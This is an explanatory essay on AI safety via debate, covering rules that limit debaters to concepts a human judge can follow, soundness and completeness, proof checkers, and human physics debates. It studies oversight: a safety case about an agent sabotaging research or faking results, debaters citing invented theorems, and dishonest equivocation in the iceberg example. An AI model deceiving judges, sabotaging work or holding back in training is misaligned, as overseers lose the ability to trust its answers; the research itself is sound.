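# Restricting AI debaters to concepts humans can follow, and what it costs

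## How AI debate works and why the judge's concepts matter

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human who knows less than either picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers consider it part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work too long or difficult for a person to review.

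Simpler training methods stop working once tasks become hard enough. A person can show a robot arm how to pick up a block. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in an unfamiliar robot body, but anyone can watch two attempts and say which was better. Debate is for harder tasks, where a person can't tell good output from bad even while looking at it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too strange. The debaters' capability advantage is whatever they know or can work out that the judge can't. Debate is only needed because of this advantage, which could also let the debaters fool the judge.

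Some of that advantage may come from concepts the judge lacks. A very capable system might reason with concepts that people have no words for, and the judge would have to guess whether an argument that used them was right. One remedy is a legibility rule, which would limit debaters to words and inference steps the judge can follow, or require them to teach a new concept before arguing with it. An argument is legible to a judge who can follow it well enough to accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. No published protocol seems to impose such a rule in full.

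### The game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each debater does whatever makes its own victory most likely.

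The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments, without listing everything relevant to the choice. If both are strong players, the result of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn from one game between two Go professionals which of them is probably better.

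After training, developers can skip the argument and simply take the answer from step 2. The debate exists to produce a training signal.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues did not try to prove the claim for human judges, and treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that the method has a serious weakness, because it needs two equally capable systems with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful, and a developer may have no grounds for assuming any of this.

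The 2018 paper included one small test using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels. Two debaters saw the full image, committed to different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. But the judge had learned beforehand what a few pixels of a 5 or an 8 look like, so it lacked information about the image rather than a concept, and neither debater could misreport a pixel. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), explains that the experiment uses debaters with greater knowledge in place of debaters with greater capabilities.

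### Counting primes with one test

Debate is meant to let a weak judge settle questions it could never work out alone. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Testing a single number for primality is fast, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the best counting method they cite still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which for n = 100 is about a million billion.

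A small example shows the mechanics. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Alice must say how many are in the lower half, 0 to 7, and how many are in the upper half, 8 to 15, and the two figures must add up to seven. The true figures are four and two, so at least one of Alice's must be false. Alice answers four and three, and Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then divides the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13. Alice divides again, claiming one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15, and Bob challenges the second pair. Alice must say which of the two is prime and picks 15. The judge checks, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win.

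Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred are enough for 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, yet the judge still only has to do some addition and a single primality test. If Alice had said six at the start and answered truthfully from then on, Bob would have had no false half to point to. A debater who lies about the total has to keep lying about smaller and smaller intervals, until the lie is about a single number that the judge can check.

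The judge needs to understand only ranges, sums and primes, all familiar concepts, throughout the debate. Alice and Bob's only advantage over the judge is that they can do more arithmetic. The example doesn't show whether debaters can shrink a dispute in the same way when it is about an idea the judge has never encountered.

### The PSPACE result and its assumptions

The general version of the argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class called P. If an AI system may hand H a solution to check, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Now let a second system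 object. Alice wins on question q if some statement x survives every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. These include perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves, and simulating a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps.

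The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake. More importantly here, the theorist can *choose* a polynomial-time judge that makes debate work for any given problem in PSPACE, and the proof supplies one that can check the final step. A developer, however, has to work with human judges and the concepts they already have. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and said they did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

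*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed the need for debaters with unlimited computation. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the disputed computation is. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in natural language, in a form that humans could judge for correctness through careful and possibly very lengthy analysis. The protocols reduce how much of this analysis humans have to do, but they don't make reasoning understandable to humans when it otherwise wouldn't be.

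### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness, two terms from the theory of proofs, describe what a legibility rule might gain and lose. A debate is sound if false answers do not win, and complete if a debater who knows a true answer can win with it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness and soundness with probabilities, for a class of yes-or-no problems and a fixed honest strategy for each side. The debate has completeness c if, whenever the right answer is yes, the honest debater for "yes" convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. It has soundness s if, whenever the right answer is no, no debater for "yes", however powerful, convinces the judge with probability above s against the honest debater for "no". The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. Running the debate several times and taking the majority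 verdict widens the gap.

Debate's soundness condition relies on an honest opponent to expose a cheating debater. In an interactive proof with one prover, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines it, a cheating prover must fail without anyone else there to expose the cheat.

A legibility rule restricts which statements either debater may make. The hope is that this improves soundness, since a liar cannot hide a false step behind a term the judge does not know. It will likely reduce completeness, because a true answer may lose if its only good argument depends on an unfamiliar concept. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance fine but thought successful lies could be disastrous. By that standard, a rule that blocks false answers is worthwhile even if it also blocks some true ones, unless those are the answers people wanted the AI for.

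The gain in soundness from restricting debaters to concepts humans can follow is less certain than it looks, because the restriction also applies to the honest debater. If the flaw in a false argument can only be described with an unfamiliar concept, the honest debater can't point it out, and the judge may accept the argument.

Irving and colleagues themselves raised the problem of the judge's concepts. They thought that if a concept can be handled mechanically, as in a disputed proof in category theory, a judge could check that the debaters had followed the procedure without understanding what it was about. They were less confident about the rest of human reasoning, which constantly relies on complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that current oversight protocols still assume that one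 person can judge each piece of a problem clearly and correctly. They warn that advanced AI research may rest on concepts alien to humans, in which case reviewers could not find the errors at all.

### Free to think, limited in what to say

Irving and colleagues emphasised that debate places no restriction on the structure of the agents. They compared it to the AlphaZero family of game-playing programs, whose neural networks look nothing like the tree of moves in Go, even though training uses that tree. They wanted debaters about as strong as systems trained without safety measures, because a safe method that produces weaker systems will lose ground to unsafe methods that don't.

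A legibility rule would preserve that freedom because it restricts only what a debater may say to the judge. The network could still reason in any concepts, then translate them into ones the judge can follow before speaking.

Restricting what a system may say in a debate can still limit what people learn from it, because the reward depends on the verdict. Suppose a system uses a forbidden concept to work out a true answer, but can find no permitted argument that persuades the judge. That answer loses, and after enough losses the system learns to open with a different answer that it can defend. Once training ends, users see only the opening answer. Irving and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which systems trained by debate turn out weaker than others. They replied, in part, that people may not want answers nobody can explain, and that waiting for explainable ones could be worth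 it if the delay is tolerable.

### The 2025 safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman agent for AI research inside a sealed data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their argument has four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well; playing it well means giving mostly correct answers; the agent keeps doing so during use because training continues; and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

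This requires assurance that the agent did not hold back from trying certain strategies in training. It also requires a protocol that withstands obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false claims in which neither debater can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has since presented the intended design. The remaining key assumption, called good human input, is that human verdicts, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach the judge.

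Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human rule on every branch. Running M would take far too much computation, so debate is meant to reach the same result with less. If judges systematically misunderstand what they read at the ends of the branches, M gives wrong answers, and debate will reproduce them even if it matches M perfectly. Judges' random mistakes should average out over the course of training, but misunderstandings they share would not.

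The evidence about human judges is modest so far. Buhl and colleagues note that debate had improved accuracy in experiments where the debaters could see material hidden from the judge, but not in those with little or no such information gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.61% after it, which means they were still wrong about four times in ten. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments on four kinds of oversight game, in which debate did best of the four at a given skill gap, but success fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger.

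Buhl and colleagues also list ways in which M itself could go wrong, two of which directly concern concepts. Some truths may be knowable only through a feel that comes from seeing very many examples, as with good taste in choosing research projects. No step-by-step argument would then establish them, which reduces completeness. A debater could also threaten soundness by defining the same term differently in different parts of an argument, so that every part passes inspection but the whole is invalid. A judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss the change in definition.

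They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post from the institute, sketches a partial fix. Bob may overrule the human's answer on a small fraction of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that holds even if a few of the human's judgements are wrong. It is hard to decide which set of questions that fraction should be measured over. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer them towards unusual questions that they often get wrong.

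## What a legibility rule can restrict: words, steps or whole arguments

A developer who wants to keep debaters within what a judge can follow has two main options, which are to limit the words debaters use or the inferences they draw. The choice matters because an inference can be bad even when the judge knows every word in it, and a judge can check a good inference without knowing what its words mean.

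### Three rules and a stronger demand

Treat an argument as a list of statements, each of them either a premise or a conclusion drawn from earlier statements. A legibility rule could then take three forms:

- Vocabulary rule: debaters may use only terms that the judge already understands.
- Step rule: debaters may use any terms, but the judge must be able to check each inference, which means telling it apart from a faulty one.
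- Teach-first rule: a debater may use a new concept only after the judge has learned it, so the permitted vocabulary grows as the debate goes on.

None of these rules requires the judge to hold the whole argument in mind and explain why its conclusion follows. A judge may be unable to do that for a long argument even when every word and step is easy. The rules also don't guarantee that the premises are true. Debate relies on the opponent to dispute false ones.

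An argument can satisfy one of these rules without satisfying another. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test flags everyone who has it, along with 5% of those who don't. Alice tells the judge that the test is 95% accurate, that it flagged Carol, and that Carol is therefore probably ill. Alice follows the vocabulary rule because she uses only familiar words, but her inference is wrong. Among 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so Carol's chance of being ill is about 2%.

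A judge who has never seen this kind of reasoning may well accept Alice's step. Under the step rule, Alice would have to break it into pieces this judge can check, such as the head count above, which would expose the mistake. Under the teach-first rule, Bob could teach the judge what a base rate is and then refute Alice in one sentence. That rule needs a test of whether the judge has learned the concept, and it is useful only if people can learn a machine's concepts fast enough.

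### Checking a step without knowing its words

Irving and colleagues give an example that works the other way round. Two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to one inference in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics:

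1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three lines and denies the fourth. The judge doesn't know what a functor is, but can replace the technical words with invented ones. The argument becomes "The blick is the dorn of a snib; there is only one snib, and a snib has only one dorn; so there is only one blick." The judge can see that the conclusion follows, so Bob wins. The argument passes the step rule but fails the vocabulary rule. The teach-first rule would allow it only after lessons on functors and adjoints, which require a good deal of other mathematics.

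The judge has checked none of the premises and relies on both debaters accepting them. Alice can't reject the premises one after another, because by naming the *first* mistake she accepted everything before it. This protection depends on Alice and Bob having opposed interests and both knowing the mathematics.

The most ordinary phrase in the example is also ambiguous. When category theorists say there is "only one" left adjoint, they usually mean that any two are interchangeable, though they may not be identical. This is harmless here if the phrase keeps that looser meaning throughout. But a dishonest debater could switch between the two senses, the trick that Buhl and colleagues warn about, and a judge who had looked only for strange words would miss it. So a judge applying the step rule needs to know which words the logic depends on, and that their meaning stays fixed. Irving and colleagues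 expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They asked whether a debater could make a flawed statement that looks logical without the opponent pointing out the flaw, and left the answer to experiment.

### A judge who sees three statements at a time

A judge may be unable to follow a long argument even when each step is simple. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow any three consecutive statements but not the whole debate. In theory, this limit doesn't reduce the range of problems debate can solve, which still includes every problem in PSPACE, provided that each statement's length grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question.

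A windowed judge can check a debate because a statement can contain everything needed for the next check. When Alice claims that there are three primes from 8 to 15, the judge can check her next division of that range without remembering how the debate got there. A Go board does much the same for an amateur, who can confirm that each move obeys the rules and count the final score to find the winner without understanding why any stone was placed where it was.

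An amateur can tell who won a finished Go game, but the result is evidence about the opening position only if both players were strong, and the legality of the moves can't establish that. A judge who checks steps without understanding the strategy behind them is also unsuitable for some training schemes. For example, Irving and colleagues considered a version of debate in which a new pair of agents speaks at each turn and the judge scores every turn separately. An amateur usually couldn't score a Go game this way, because they can't say which moves were mistakes even after seeing the whole game.

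The latest statements in an ordinary argument rarely summarize what came before as well as a Go board does. A debater might define a term in statement 4, add an exception in statement 31 and rely on the term in statement 90. A judge who sees only three statements at a time could not tell whether the exception still applied. Debaters could restate the definition each time, but this would make the debate longer.

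Irving and colleagues suspected that people would judge less well through a window because it feels unnatural, and there is some evidence for this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

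### A checkable answer without an explanation

Evidence that an answer is right is different from an account of how the model found it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's Claude Fable model. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how a map stretches space near each point. It held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map must be reversible. The post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, gives a map that sends the point (x, y, z) to a new point with these three coordinates:

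(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply can check that this map is not reversible. The inputs (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both give (0, 2, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. The other half of the check is a routine calculus exercise, which shows that the Jacobian determinant is always −2. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says other mathematicians verified the example easily because it is short.

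None of this explains where the formula came from, though the result is no less certain without that explanation. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said the problem was hard to solve but a solution was relatively easy to verify, and he did not know how Alpöge had found one, according to Lidovky.cz's *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku*.

Asking the model for an explanation may not help the judge. Zhang and colleagues review research showing that a model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, and can omit factors that biased it. Explanations tuned to sound plausible may even mislead people. A legibility rule is therefore better applied to the evidence for a claim, which the judge can test, than to the model's account of how it reached that claim. Developers can also train models to give answers that are easier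 to check, though this has made the answers somewhat less accurate.

### What a proof checker replaces

The Jacobian counterexample fits in a social media post, but most hard results need long arguments. Computer-checked proofs are the best reason not to require people to understand those arguments at all.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns the diameter of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's sides are called facets, and its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube has three dimensions, six facets and a diameter of three. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes Δ(d, n) for the largest diameter of any d-dimensional polytope with n facets. The conjecture held that Δ(d, n) never exceeds some fixed polynomial in d and n. In 2010,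 Kalai led an online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove it.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by one of its models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the paper is 57 pages long and comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, admits to not having looked at the proof and believes the result because of the Lean certificate. The counterexample itself is too large to inspect directly. When Huiberts asked an AI system for the dimension of the smallest polytope in the construction, it answered 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a number with about ten billion billion digits.

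A small program called the kernel checks Lean proofs by confirming that every step follows from basic axioms. Any program can have bugs, so developers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Its main example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026, again with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to read. The non-profit that develops the language ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day.

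Before language models could write proofs, mathematicians had already accepted some that no person had read. For example, 40 computers took half an hour to settle the last open dimension of Keller's conjecture, which is about covering space with identical cubes. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Search Settles 90-Year-Old Math Problem* (2020) describes the resulting argument as too sprawling for humans to understand, although a separate program could confirm it.

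In all these cases the kernel replaces the step rule. It checks every inference, even when the proof is long or uses unfamiliar terms, so two AI systems would have nothing useful to debate about whether the proof is valid.

### What people still have to read

A Lean file for the Hirsch result has to define a polytope, an edge and a diameter, state the theorem and then prove it. Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement under those definitions. Someone has to read the file to check that the definitions and statement match the original conjecture and that the file hasn't added axioms of its own.

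A mistake in a definition could make the exercise worthless. Suppose a file defined "edge" too narrowly, so that some corners of a polytope had no route between them. If it also counted a missing route as infinitely long, those corners would be further apart than any polynomial bound, and a few lines could "disprove" the conjecture. The kernel would accept those lines because they would validly prove a statement, even though it was the wrong one.

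This reading takes much less work than reading the proof. For one release of results with Lean certificates, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read in place of 249 pages. But the reader does have to understand those statements, so the vocabulary rule still applies to the claim, though no longer to the argument. Huiberts could explain what the Hirsch disproof means for the simplex method, a standard technique for optimisation problems, without reading the argument, because the claim was about polytopes and diameters. If a model proved a theorem about an object it had invented, Lean could certify the proof just as well, but readers would have to learn the object's definition before they could understand the theorem.

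The English version of a proof needs separate checking too. After OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Checking one proof doesn't show that another is correct, even if both reach the same conclusion. A debater who translated a machine-checked proof into plain language for a judge would face the same problem.

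Much of AI mathematics also still lacks formal proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published 719 manuscripts, and about 42% of their main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

### Why mathematicians still want to understand

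Even when results can be checked reliably, researchers still expect authors to understand them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it added the requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules still let authors and reviewers use AI. Seo In-suk, a mathematician at Seoul National University, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *15-year-old claims AI helped crack 300-year-old math puzzle* that authors must understand every aspect of a paper and be able to answer questions about it.

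A reader who understands a proof can notice that one of its steps is important, while a checker can only confirm that the step is correct. While reading a long OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that an intermediate step contained a major result in its own right, a lower bound on the size of circuits that detect duplicates in a list. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir could not tell whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

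A certificate also doesn't distinguish a clumsy proof from an illuminating one. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, spent a year working with AI models on a conjecture about rearranging objects by swapping neighbours, which resulted in a proof of about 150 pages, with more than 100,000 lines of Lean. A newer model then started from scratch and within hours found two ideas that brought the proof below 30 pages. Lean accepted both versions. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) explains that the second is appealing because a much shorter proof can show a better grasp of the underlying structure.

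These examples are a reason not to require judges to understand the whole argument in every debate. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need to understand its proof. Understanding matters more to people who want to use the ideas elsewhere or see what else they imply. A developer should therefore decide whether the debate is meant to provide only an answer or also an understanding of the argument before choosing how strict the rule should be.

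### Questions that no program can check

Lean can check a mathematical argument because mathematicians agree on the axioms, definitions and rules of inference before the argument starts. Few of the questions people would put to AI debaters have this kind of prior agreement.

Before Lean could check an argument about whether a new training method makes AI models more honest, somebody would have to define honesty precisely, say how to measure it, and write down everything relevant about models and their training as axioms. People who disagreed about the answer would then disagree about the definitions and axioms, so most of the dispute would remain even if Lean confirmed that the conclusion followed from them.

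The inferences also differ from those in a proof, where each step is valid or invalid. An argument about the world usually has to combine several inconclusive pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute narrows to a single consideration. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but it may fail otherwise. If two reports of an effect draw on the same data, each can look sound in isolation, and a judge who adds them will count the data twice. To see the error, the judge also has to look at how the reports relate.

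Some arguments combine evidence by a method that is new to the judge. A person who doesn't understand probability, for example, can't properly check an argument that relies on it. Irving and colleagues think that more advanced arguments may depend on reasoning methods that no human yet knows. A debater would first have to persuade the judge that such a method was sound, which the researchers concede might be impossible. The step rule would exclude these arguments, while the teach-first rule would admit them if the debater succeeded in teaching the judge the method. That is likely to be harder than teaching the judge a word.

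### Accepting a claim on a few checks

Zhang and colleagues study how much a person can verify without a complete formal proof or access to the model's internal workings. They call their goal verifiability without transparency. A single model, the prover, makes a claim, and a human verifier asks for details and checks them without having to read the entire argument. There is no second debater to point out mistakes.

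The claim stays fixed throughout. Each passed check adds evidence, and the verifier accepts the claim once the total crosses a threshold set in advance. It rejects the claim at the first failed check or when the permitted rounds run out. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but add no evidence. Under this protocol, a model could teach the verifier a new concept, but it would still have to pass enough checks for its claim to be accepted.

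A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. One way to ensure this is to choose what to check at random. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all J of its requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records, a schedule that breaks any requirement will fail with probability at least 1/J.

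Some tasks allow much better odds. Zhang and colleagues use a test devised by Freivalds for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To test whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, computing AB in full takes a million multiplications, while one test takes about 30,000 simple operations. The verifier can do this without learning how the model found C.

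The theory allows for human error. Suppose the verifier carries out each matrix test correctly 98% of the time. If every mistake favoured the model, a wrong product would pass one test at most 52% of the time, four in a row at most 7.3%, and five at most 3.8%. A verifier who will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product therefore needs five tests. If the model always responds adequately, a correct product passes all five at least 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90%. Ten tests reduce the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 0.14%, but they also reduce the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct one to about 82%.

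The example shows that soundness and completeness can trade off even when every check is legible. Each added check gives both false and true claims another chance to fail. Because human effort is limited, it also leaves less for each check. Zhang and colleagues prove that small checks can meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort cannot, but only if splitting the work makes each check sufficiently easier.

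Their guarantees are only as reliable as two figures that someone has to supply for each task, namely how often a check lets a false claim through and how often a person does the check wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid needing the second figure in their theory of debate by treating human judgements as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured it. In their simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. It rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend, but the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

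The theory covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and it needs a check whose reliability at exposing errors can be calculated. A conference schedule and a matrix product meet both conditions. The theory doesn't cover a claim that one research plan is more promising than another, so the judge has to rely on the debaters' words and on an opponent's ability to expose a bad step.

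## Whether familiar words stop a dishonest debater

The main argument for making debaters use words the judge knows is that unclear words help liars. It has four steps:

1. A judge can reward only what the judge can assess.
2. A debater who uses an unclear term can decide later what it meant.
3. The opponent can't expose the change of meaning within the time and attention the judge has.
4. So unfamiliar terms, which are the least clear to the judge, favour the dishonest debater.

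Step 1 is hard to dispute. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have no reason to take care over anything a layperson can't see, so the answers would become lazy and wrong. An AI system trained on a layperson's verdicts has the same incentive.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a protocol that applies part of such a rule. A model called Alice solves a mathematics problem, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Alice may use standard undergraduate definitions and facts without proof, but if she relies on a more advanced result without proving it, the judge must mark the solution incorrect. The instructions warn that Alice may cite results that don't exist, and a judge with no search tool would struggle to detect an invented theorem.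 The restriction blocks that lie, but it also requires the judge to reject a correct solution that cites a real advanced theorem without proof.

### Human debates about physics

The remaining steps of the argument are about what happens in actual debates, which a team at OpenAI studied in the second half of 2019 with people standing in for capable AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who didn't know the physics.

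The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues chose these puzzles partly because they require concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They give no figure for how close they came.

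In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour did not reliably reach the right answer. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. When asked whether an answer still held if the ice had an uneven density, one debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with.

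The team therefore structured the debates. Each side made its case in two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then objected to the other side's case. The debate then restarted from one disputed objection, and this repeated until the last round was about a single narrow claim. Whoever won that round won the debate. This structure made it harder to change the subject, but it also made each claim's exact meaning matter more, and 250 characters were often too few to explain that meaning.

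### The iceberg argument

One dishonest argument was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. According to the argument, when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

The trick is in what "its displacement" covers. Suppose the iceberg has 1,000 cm³ of ice, weighing 900 grams, around a 500 cm³ air pocket that lies below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 900 cm³, of which the air accounts for 500 and the ice for 400. Once the air escapes and water fills the pocket, the ice sinks until 900 cm³ of it is submerged. The ice's displacement has more than doubled, from 400 to 900 cm³, but the total is still 900 cm³, so the water level hasn't changed and nothing spills.

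Alice is the dishonest debater and Bob is the honest one. If Bob denies that the displacement increased, Alice says she meant the displacement of the ice, which did increase. If Bob denies that an increase would make the water spill, Alice says she meant the total displacement, and a larger total would raise the water. Each defence works when the judge looks at only one part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a person makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

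Bob can try to explain to the judge that Alice first used the phrase to argue that the water spills, which requires the total to rise, but now defends only a rise in the displacement of the ice. Explanations like this sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

The iceberg argument supports steps 2 and 3, but it also shows that a vocabulary rule would not be enough. "Iceberg", "air", "water" and "spills" are everyday words, and a judge can learn what "displacement" means in a minute. A step rule would not help either if the judge checked each inference separately, because each is sound on one reading. Under a teach-first rule, a lesson on displacement would help only if it distinguished the ice from the whole iceberg, so somebody would have to foresee that this distinction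 mattered. The phrase could also refer to the volume of ice under the water or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air.

Barnes and colleagues expected ambiguity to get much worse with more complex and unfamiliar concepts. Restricting debaters to familiar concepts could therefore leave a dishonest debater fewer ambiguities to exploit, but it would not remove those in ordinary language.

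### Questioning a saved copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. The opponent can ask several times and choose which answer to show the judge. Most of the questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up none of the judge's time.

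In the iceberg debate, Bob asks saved copies of Alice whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If they answer "only ice", Bob attacks the inference, because more submerged ice doesn't mean more displaced water overall. If they answer "ice and air", he attacks the premise, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. If they refuse to answer, he rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

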